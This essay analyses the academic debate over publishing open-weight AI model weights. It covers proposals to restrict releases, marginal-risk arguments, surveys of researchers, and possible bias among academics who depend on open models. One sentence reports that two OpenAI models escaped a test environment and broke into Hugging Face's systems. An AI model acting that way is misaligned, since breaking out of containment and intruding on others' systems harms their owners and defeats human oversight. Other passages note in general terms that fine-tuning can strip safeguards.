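Other academics had already called for tighter limits than those in SB 1047. In 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, written partly by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and the University of Virginia, proposed keeping some future models closed at first.

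In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that countries agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. None of the three worked at a university. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They compared such weights to a published "cookbook" for biological weapons, which terrorists could use forever. They argued that public release could be worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to build such weapons.

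Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a company verify the identity of virologists who study dangerous pathogens and then give them access to capabilities it withholds from others. This would help virologists who want the model's answers, but not computer scientists who want to examine its weights.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues call for research instead of a ban in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the main academic paper on the subject from that year. They describe 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. The 22 authors include Bengio, Hendrycks, four of Kapoor's co-authors on the 2024 paper, and the lead author of the 2023 proposal to keep some models closed. They value open weights for research, and note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

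Much of Casper and colleagues' paper concerns safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In recent experiments, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and one team's filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did. But that filter also removed many harmless documents, and another team found that filtering did not work on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most hope to make doing so expensive.

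Other proposals from 2026 are about when to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* combines its tiered approach with investment in preparing society for misuse, and presents this as "securing" open innovation rather than restricting it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. An open model should trigger concern earlier than a closed model with the same dangerous ability, because its developer can't add protections after release. None of the contributors represents a university; they work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, which has published some of the strongest open models and would have to follow these limits itself.

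### The marginal-risk argument

The most developed academic argument against restrictions concerns marginal risk. If open models add little to what criminals can already do, restricting the weights sacrifices the benefits and prevents very little harm. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for assessing the added risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. Suppose that a criminal group wants to break into companies' networks through flaws in common software:

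1. Specify the threat. Who are the attackers, what do they want, and how would the model help them?
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. The group can already run programs that search for flaws, or buy a ready-made attack.
3. Look at existing defences. Companies search their own software for flaws, pay outsiders to report them and issue fixes.
4. Find evidence of the added risk. An experiment could compare how many working attacks similar people build with the model and without it.
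5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. If companies can use the same model to find the flaws first, the danger may be small.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly companies install fixes.

Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons. They found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. They thought this risk was low for automatically finding software flaws, where there was already evidence from earlier technology. Overall, they concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which does not show that open models are safe.

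Open weights have clearly added risk in at least one area. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A company that runs a closed image model can block such requests and ban the users who make them, and older image-editing software requires much more skill.

Studies often skip the first step of the method. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) found that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang proposes specifying attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because a model that gives no help to a well-funded state laboratory might help a lone biology graduate a great deal, or the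 other way round.

### What should a new model be compared with?

One objection to the marginal-risk argument is that the baseline rises with each release. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that of earlier ones, so the marginal risks of all releases add up to the total increase since there were no open models. If a regulator approved every release that added less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, 30 releases could together add almost 3 percentage points, even if the regulator had correctly judged each increase to be small.

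I find this convincing as an objection to judging releases one at a time, but it doesn't really apply to the original method. In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with a world without any, so earlier open models aren't in the baseline. The total grows unchecked only if each developer compares its new model with the last one somebody else released.

Zhang describes how OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open and closed models before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

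These results suggest that publishing gpt-oss added little to what other open models had already made available, and that open models as a group had come close to expert knowledge in a dangerous field. The comparison with the closed model is of little use for judging marginal risk, because users can't simply remove that model's safeguards. A written test also can't show whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

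Still, a government deciding about one model can't undo earlier releases. If five equally capable models are already public, blocking a sixth achieves almost nothing. To control the total effect of releases, a government has to adopt a rule for the whole series in advance and judge it by comparing a world with the rule to a world without it.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem of small steps by choosing a threshold. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and no textbook, search engine or existing model could, nearly all of the risk would be marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues' method would then also support keeping the weights private. The two camps agree on this in principle, but disagree about whether such a model is near and what to do when nobody can tell.

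It therefore matters a great deal whether regulators require proof of danger or proof of safety. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang notes that, in the same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If regulators wait for proof of danger before they act, developers will publish some dangerous models, but no highly capable model will meet a requirement to prove safety. A reasonable compromise is to ask for stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm gets worse, though someone still has to decide how much evidence each level of harm requires.

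### How dangerous are the next open models?

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about models like Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. By August 2026, Stanford HAI was describing Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) as the most powerful open-weight models yet, and close to the best American systems. In September, Zhipu's newest open model was reported to roughly match Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits.

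This evidence weakens the academic case against restrictions in cybersecurity. In 2024, it was reasonable to say that nobody had shown that open models added much risk. But a model that builds working exploits without help poses a much more serious risk than one that helps find flaws, so the 2024 assessment needs updating.

The same evidence is also a problem for supporters of restriction. Zhipu's open model reportedly matched Mythos Preview only five months after Mythos Preview's developer withheld that model from general release. A five-month delay is useful if companies use it to fix their software. But a rule that bound only American developers would have delayed this capability but not prevented it, and once Zhipu's model was public, an equally capable American open model would have added little risk.

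Open models also help defenders. Brookings points out that the safeguards on closed models can prevent people from using them to find and patch security holes. It cites Hugging Face's investigation after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still uncertain. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggested attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

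The largest models are also hard to run. Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk of frontier open models among well-resourced attackers. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s costing about $450,000. I think the hardware requirement offers only modest protection, because a criminal can rent the chips for a few hours or use a smaller model distilled from the large one. Many people will use a hosting company instead, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with hosts. However, serious attackers are the most likely to avoid these companies.

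There is much less public evidence on the newest open models for biology. Results from 2025 are a poor guide to models with several times as many weights. Supporters and opponents of restriction both have good reason to want careful experiments, including ones that measure what people can actually do in a laboratory.

### Would restrictions work?

Opponents of limits on American models often argue that the limits would help China. A Just Security analysis argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress, and would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models. Lambert and Xu predict that regulating open source because of China would have the same effects.

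There is some evidence that policies meant to contain a rival can backfire. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that as geopolitical constraints tightened, Chinese developers increased their activity on open-source language-model projects substantially more than American developers did. Chinese open models then spread widely through scientific research. The researchers suggest that American policy may have unintentionally encouraged this. But other things changed in the same period, including the quality of Chinese models, and containment policies differ from a limit on publishing weights. The study gives good reason to expect side effects, though it is weak evidence of their size.

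Hendrycks and colleagues answer this objection by proposing an international agreement modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But an agreement not to publish weights would be easier to monitor in one important respect, because a country can't hide a public release the way it can hide a laboratory. It could still let someone leak the weights and deny responsibility.

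Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them for now. China's draft controls and Z.ai's work on stricter release limits make such an agreement less far-fetched than it seemed in 2023, but neither guarantees that a Chinese company will withhold its next model. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to reach any fixed level of capability, so even a successful agreement would mostly delay the spread of that capability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and want governments to use the delay to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

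### How much does concentrated control matter?

Some academics oppose restrictions mainly because they don't want a few companies to control AI. Landay worries that these companies would decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values a model reflects. He points to June's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as a bargaining chip. Kapoor and colleagues argue that when many products depend on the same model, they may all fail in the same way.

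If a few companies or governments gained lasting control over very powerful AI, that might also be impossible to undo. This is a serious reply to the claim that only open release is irreversible. Nobody seems to have a good way to compare that danger with the danger of a pandemic that an open model helped cause, and I suspect different intuitions about the two explain much of the disagreement.

Open weights only partly solve the problem of concentrated power. They let many people use and alter a model, but a handful of companies still decide whether to train and publish the next one. Landay makes the same point, saying the result is "Same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" just means downloadable.

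The scope of a restriction also affects how much power it would concentrate. A ban on all large open models would leave universities and small companies dependent on closed ones, while a ban on only those with expert-level virology skills would leave nearly all other open models available. But the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make a model useful also make it dangerous. If developers can't separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, the best open models will have to stop improving at some point while closed models continue, and the gap between the public and the leading companies will grow.

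Research on filtering could ease this conflict. If developers can reliably keep dangerous virology knowledge out of a model without making it much worse at everything else, they could publish very capable models that fall below a biological threshold. Casper and colleagues are less sure that this would work in cybersecurity, where a model that can find and fix a flaw has learned most of what it needs to exploit it.

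## What do surveys show about researchers' views on risk and openness?

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers favour openness and that many also worry about misuse. Surveys reach a wider group than open letters, which are a poor guide to what most researchers think because people who sign them usually feel more strongly than their colleagues. But the one survey that asked directly about withholding powerful models had at most 13 academic respondents.

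### Review and sharing in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues conducted in September and October 2019. The 524 respondents had all published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it. The team also asked which parts of their work researchers should share.

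Someone can want both review and openness. If a university reviewed a hundred papers and held back one, the other 99 would appear as usual. Reviewers can also approve a paper that describes a method but hold back the trained model. OpenAI was doing much the same with GPT-2 at the time of the survey, which ended a few weeks before the company released the full weights. Respondents endorsed review by the institutions that do the research, which they could do without supporting government licensing.

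The researchers surveyed in 2019 had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. Academics have since come to rely on models from some of the companies those researchers trusted least, including Llama from Facebook (now Meta) and Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi from Chinese companies. Academics can rely on a company's models without trusting it much, because once they have downloaded a model they depend on the company mainly for the next one.

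These results are mainly of historical interest. In 2019, pre-publication review mostly concerned papers and fairly small models, and a researcher who supported it then may think differently about a model with a trillion weights. The main results also combine answers from academics and company researchers.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. It published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025 and a paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a year later. The team emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had published AI papers between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. They came from 92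 countries, though a quarter worked in the United States and only 8% in China. The survey was in English only, which may have kept some Chinese researchers from answering.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and only 5.3% of the people invited finished it. Low response rates are common in surveys of scientists, and they matter most if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection. Researchers who care about AI's effects on society may well have been more willing to answer questions about them.

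One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote their own answers, and the team sorted 3,718 of them into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning possible catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in academia and industry.

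O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy. It is good evidence that few researchers put this risk first, but very weak evidence of how likely or severe they think it is, because each person could name only one worry. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with false information. That researcher might well answer "misinformation", because it is already happening and affects people they know. Another might think extinction has a one-in-a-thousand chance but still answer "extinction", because the outcome would be so terrible. Only the second would be included in the 3%, although the first thinks extinction is 50 times as likely.

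The 3% figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will share human values and stay under human control, and some of those people probably had catastrophes in mind. Another 2.0% named advanced AI, such as superintelligence, and 1.0% named the disempowerment of humans. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 10.4%, nearly the same as malicious use, but the true total is somewhat lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories.

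In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

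The two results are compatible. A typical researcher could put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, which is alarmingly high, and still worry more about something else. But the 5% doesn't measure the actual risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treated researchers as if their expertise allowed them to predict the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain they are. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. The answers are still useful for learning how likely researchers think extinction is, which a question about their top worry can't show.

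The UCL question is an equally poor measure of how much researchers mind the computing gap. Only 0.6% named the cost of AI as their greatest worry, and 0.9% named the state of AI research, such as its leading edge no longer being in universities. A researcher who struggles badly to get GPUs may still think fraud or unemployment matters more.

### Do researchers want advanced models to be open?

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that most researchers who answered the UCL survey in the summer of 2024 agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". Their view contrasts with an earlier prediction by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recounted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

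The team deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so one respondent may have taken it to mean published weights and another the training data and code as well. "Advanced" is just as vague. Many respondents may have pictured Llama 3, which Meta had released that spring, rather than a model that can build cyber exploits on its own. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities and worries about those that have them. A question that doesn't mention capability can't capture that view, which is probably common.

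The paper doesn't break down the answers on open-source models by sector, so it doesn't show whether academics favoured openness more than researchers in industry did. But 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, so a majority of the whole sample probably means a majority of academics too.

Respondents named malicious use as their greatest worry more often than anything else, and it is also the main argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, sector, optimism and two other attitudes, but not by views on open source, so we don't know whether the people who named malicious use were less likely to want open models. They may hardly overlap with the researchers who want open models, since only about one in ten respondents named malicious use. Or many researchers may see the danger and think that openness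 is worth the risk. The second possibility fits another survey that the UCL team describes, in which Bao and colleagues classified 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

Researchers may also want open models for reasons unrelated to their own experiments. A majority in the UCL survey agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and 3.9% were most worried about the concentration of power. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of the respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, but about four in ten said it shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should.

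Two thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. If more than half wanted advanced models to be open-source, at least a sixth agreed with both statements. It is hard to satisfy both views in policy if liability leads developers to keep their weights private, as critics of SB 1047 feared. But the survey question was about responsibility in general, not legal liability, and some respondents may have meant only that developers should test their models carefully.

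In the UCL survey, 47% of academics thought that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of respondents in industry. The difference is small, but the view could limit openness. Publishing training data makes it easy for anyone to find material used without permission, and a developer can keep such material hidden by publishing only the weights.

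### The 2023 survey on withholding models

The most direct evidence on release comes from a much smaller survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). Of the 92 experts invited from companies, academia and civil society, 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) should do.

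One statement was that these companies should keep powerful models closed unless they could show that open-sourcing them was "sufficiently safe". Of the 51 experts, 43 (84.3%) agreed, most of them strongly, and seven (13.7%) disagreed. The table gives the results for this and related statements. The last three columns show average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

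| What the companies should do | Share who agreed | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 84.3% | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an API | 76.5% | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92.2% | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 84.3% | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
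| Review research for possible harms before publishing it | 98.0% | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.45 |

Academics were slightly more willing than company staff to keep powerful models closed and less enthusiastic about giving researchers API access, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Their direction is the opposite of what one would expect if academics simply wanted as much access as possible. The academic group is also tiny. Schuett and colleagues list 11 academics in one place and 13 in another. With 11, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the group's average by 0.36, three times the gap between academics and company staff on open-sourcing.

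The team also reports that company staff agreed significantly more than academics with the 50 statements overall (1.54 versus 1.16). This is hard to reconcile with the averages it lists for each statement, which come to about 1.4 for both groups. The survey is therefore weak evidence of any difference between them.

The experts were also far from typical AI researchers. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. The academics who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell, who later supported SB 1047, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about existential risk. A survey of people who fine-tune open models every day might have produced quite different results.

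The 84% of experts who agreed that developers should show a powerful model is sufficiently safe before open-sourcing it did not necessarily support a ban. The statement didn't define "sufficiently" safe or "powerful", so a supporter and an opponent of open release could both agree with it, even if one thought every open model of 2023 passed the test and the other thought none did. It also covered only what companies should do, not whether governments should force them. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. On average, only 4.6% of the experts disagreed with a statement, so the 13.7% who disagreed about open-sourcing made it one of the more controversial proposals.

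Much of the apparent disagreement between these experts and the UCL respondents about open models could come from who answered and how the teams phrased their statements. A researcher could consistently want advanced models to be open-source as a rule and expect developers to prove first that the most powerful ones are safe.

### What the surveys leave out

No survey seems to have linked researchers' access to computing, or their use of open models, to their views on release, so there is no direct evidence on whether academics who need open weights are more likely to support their release. Surveys of computing access focus on hardware and budgets, and the published results of the opinion surveys don't separate people who work with downloaded weights from people who don't.

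The closest substitute for survey data on these views is *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which links the funding and computing that scientists receive to the models they use. Scientists with cloud credits from companies tended to use closed models through an API, while those with their own hardware or time on shared supercomputers used open weights more often. Public funding was also associated with greater use of open models. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way, since a scientist who already plans to work with open weights has good reason to apply for GPUs instead of cloud credits. The data also don't show what these scientists think about release policy, because someone who uses Qwen every day may still want the government to review the next version.

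The opinions are also out of date, because all three surveys with questions on publication or openness came before DeepSeek's R1 and the dispute of July 2026. Researchers who favoured open models in 2024 may have changed their minds once an open-weight model could reportedly build complete cyber exploits on its own. Or they may have become more supportive, because the best open models are now much more useful for research.

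A better survey would be feasible. It would need about 400 academics who use open weights and 400 who don't to reliably detect a ten-point difference in support for a restriction. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) collected responses from 2,385 machine-learning researchers, 82.8% of them academics, although its subject was peer review rather than model release.

Surveys would have to ask much more specific questions than they have so far. Respondents could say how many GPUs they have and whether their current project needs model weights, and then consider particular cases, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a virus. For each case, they could estimate the added risk and say separately whether they would allow the release. A single question about whether models should be open can't show whether two researchers disagree about the risk or agree on it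 but value openness differently.

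## Does dependence on open models change how academics judge the risks?

If a survey found that academics who need open weights consider releasing them safer than other academics do, the result alone wouldn't show why. Needing the models might have swayed their judgment, people who already thought openness was safe might be more likely to take up this kind of work, or using the models might have taught these academics something about the danger that others don't know.

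### Five explanations

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on Qwen might read a study that calls open models dangerous, look hard for flaws in its methods and find some, as one can in almost any study. The student might then overlook equally serious flaws in a reassuring study, and may sincerely believe that both got a fair reading.

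In a selection effect, researchers form their opinion of the risks before they come to depend on open models. Someone who thinks publishing powerful weights is reckless may not want to build a career on them, and may prefer to work on theory or join a company that keeps its models closed. The people left in open-model research would then be less worried on average, even if working with open models had not changed anyone's views.

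Academics who use open models may also know more about them. Someone who has spent a year watching a model fail at planning laboratory work has a reason to doubt that it could guide a novice through making a virus. But a researcher who has removed a model's safeguards in an afternoon may worry more than a colleague who has only read about doing so.

A field's norms could also explain the link. Programmers have shared code for decades, and many computer scientists learn as students that good scientists share their work. They may use open models and trust open release because their colleagues do both. If so, a theorist in the same department who never downloads a model would also come to trust open release.

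Finally, there may be no link between academics' dependence on open models and how they judge the risks. The people who sign open letters are a small fraction of AI researchers. A few academics may need open weights and be vocal about it, while thousands of others use them and have no particular view on release.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The table lists what to expect if only one of them were.

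| Explanation | When a researcher comes to need open weights | Where the link should be strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated reasoning | Their estimate of the risk falls quickly, without new information | Among people whom a proposed limit would hurt, on questions where the evidence is unclear |
| Selection | Nothing changes, because the opinion came first | Among people who chose their own topic |
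| Knowledge | Their estimate rises or falls gradually and becomes more accurate | On questions that their experiments address |
| Norms of the field | Their estimate changes only if they also get new colleagues | Between fields, not between users and non-users in the same field |
| No link | Nothing changes | Only among people who sign public letters |

The predictions differ most clearly for people who did not choose to depend on open models. Many doctoral students work on whatever their supervisor has a grant for. If a supervisor assigns a student to a project on an open model, selection can't explain a later change in the student's view. A change in the first few weeks would point to motivated reasoning, because knowledge should take months of experiments to build up.

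Checking forecasts against outcomes would help to tell knowledge from bias. When users of open models expect less harm than other people do, their forecasts probably reflect knowledge if they turn out to be accurate, and bias if they are repeatedly too low.

### Motivated reasoning and its limits

Kunda (1990) reviewed psychological experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. To build one, they search their memory for facts and rules that support the desired conclusion. They don't notice that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

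In one experiment, people read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that caffeine slowed the disease. Heavy coffee drinkers who read the bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound than people with nothing to fear from the result. Despite this bias, they still recognised the strongest parts of the study as strong.

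Most experiments of this kind can't separate what people want to believe from what they already believed, and any survey of academics would have the same problem. In 1965, researchers found that smokers were less convinced than non-smokers by an official report on the dangers of smoking. The smokers may not have wanted to believe it, but they may also have already thought smoking fairly safe, which could be why they smoked. Kunda tried to separate these explanations by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not the ones said to be at risk. It also made no difference among women when the article described the risk as mild.

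All these experiments are more than 35 years old, and psychologists have since found that many well-known results from that era don't replicate. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is.

If dependence on open weights biases how academics judge the risks, the bias should be largest where the evidence is least conclusive. Open image models have clearly made it easier to produce sexual images of children, and hardly any researcher could convince themselves otherwise. It is much harder to establish whether the newest language models would help a novice make a biological weapon, so readers can find respectable reasons for whichever answer they prefer.

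Scientific training probably helps academics resist motivated reasoning, but not reliably. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Academics likewise expect criticism from reviewers and rivals. But careful reasoning can still be one-sided. The law professor Dan Kahan, interviewed for Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, points to research in which expert scientists at least sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. He adds that people who see motivated reasoning only in their opponents may be showing it themselves.

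Trying to be objective may not be enough either. In a 1984 experiment that Kunda cites, people judged research on capital punishment more harshly when it contradicted their views. Telling them to be unbiased did not reduce the bias, but it disappeared when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

### Sponsors and conclusions in medicine

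Medical researchers have measured how much a study's conclusions vary with who pays for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different sources of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second.

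Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding (patients or doctors not knowing who had received which treatment). A company can influence the result in other ways, such as comparing its drug with a weak competitor or not publishing a failure. It may also drop poor drugs before they reach an expensive trial, which raises its success rate without any bias. That makes high rates hard to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in about 80% of those with mixed funding.

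Some reviews find no effect of funding, but at least one had a sample too small to be much of a counterexample. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula, and reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. Only 11 of the trials had clearly independent funding. Seven of those (64%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). The industry-funded trials were 1.26 times as likely to reach a positive conclusion, almost the same ratio as in the Cochrane review, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

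Academics who advise on open weights are mostly giving opinions rather than running trials, so they can be compared with doctors who give advice while having conflicts of interest. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, found that financial conflicts were associated with more favourable recommendations. A summary of the journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, gives a ratio of 1.26 from 21 studies, with a plausible range of 1.09 to 1.44. The studies could not rule out other differences between experts with and without such ties. For example, a company may well hire a doctor as a consultant because the doctor already likes its drug.

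Nejstgaard and colleagues could not determine whether non-financial conflicts of interest affect recommendations. This gap is relevant here because a scientist's wish to keep using a free model is a non-financial interest.

### Self-interest and political opinions

Political psychologists have studied interests that are closer to the academics' own. Around 1990, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of surveys and concluded that self-interest is usually a weak predictor of people's views on public policy. In the United States, for example, white parents whose children faced busing to desegregate schools were hardly more opposed to it than other white adults. Self-interest mattered more when the personal stakes were large and clear. Californian homeowners who stood to save a lot of money were noticeably more supportive of cutting property taxes.

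Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue the opposite in an essay for ProSocial World. They think earlier researchers defined self-interest so narrowly that they could hardly find any. They count support for a policy as self-interested if the policy helps people like the respondent, such as their own ethnic or religious group. Most of their evidence is correlations between demographic characteristics and opinions, so it raises the same doubts about cause as the smoking study.

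Their definition affects how large a stake academics are counted as having. A professor with a permanent job and a finished project may lose little personally from a ban on open weights, but the professor's students, department and field could lose a lot. This professor has almost no stake under the narrow definition but a considerable one under the broad definition.

### Which case do academics resemble?

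Alibaba has far fewer ways to influence an academic who downloads Qwen than a drug company has to influence a doctor whose trial it sponsors. Alibaba doesn't pay the academic, choose the research question or see the results before publication, and it can't take back the downloaded copy. The ratios from medicine are therefore probably too high for academics who merely use open models, and even those ratios imply only a moderate shift in opinion.

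Most academics are better compared to the typical respondent in the surveys that Sears and Funk reviewed. Researchers who use small or easily replaced models would hardly notice a limit on frontier models and may never have thought about one.

A minority of academics are more like the Californian homeowners. Someone who has spent years studying the internals of the largest open models knows exactly what they would lose under a ban, which might include their career. Governments are also especially likely to consult these researchers, because they understand the models best. Dependence on open models could therefore have a tiny average effect on academics' judgment but a much larger effect among those who testify. The effect should also vary with the proposal, since a delay of a few weeks gives almost nobody a reason to fool themselves about the risks.

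### Company money in academic AI research

Some academics do take money from technology companies, which brings them closer to the medical cases. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades funded scientists to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They argue that because governments rely on academics for advice about AI, these academics should not have interests that cloud their judgment. They describe funding as a way for companies to appear socially responsible, influence events and decisions at universities, steer the plans of individual scientists and find receptive academics they can use. They want universities to discuss whether to accept such money and on what conditions.

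In the September 2020 abstract of their paper, Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" the academic landscape. A later version has "can actively distort", which is easier to defend because evidence that companies fund many academics shows that they have the means to influence research, but not that the academics would have reached different conclusions without the money.

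A company that looks for receptive academics selects and funds people who already agree with it. The money can still distort the debate without changing any of their minds. If the company gives these professors larger laboratories, more students and more invitations to speak, a government will hear from them more often.

The tobacco comparison is also a poor fit for open weights. Tobacco companies all wanted the public to think that smoking was safe, but technology companies disagree about open release. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Meta has published many models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. A grant from "Big Tech" could sway a researcher for or against open release, so a study of funding would have to record which company paid.

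Counting funded academics is difficult. In 2017, critics complained that the Google Transparency Project's study of Google-funded academics included researchers who had never received money from Google. They also noted that the project's only known funder was Oracle, which was fighting Google in court at the time. Oracle's involvement was a good reason to check the list, but only the errors showed that the list was wrong. An academic's need for open weights is likewise a reason to check their argument, but not to reject it.

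### Evidence from AI researchers

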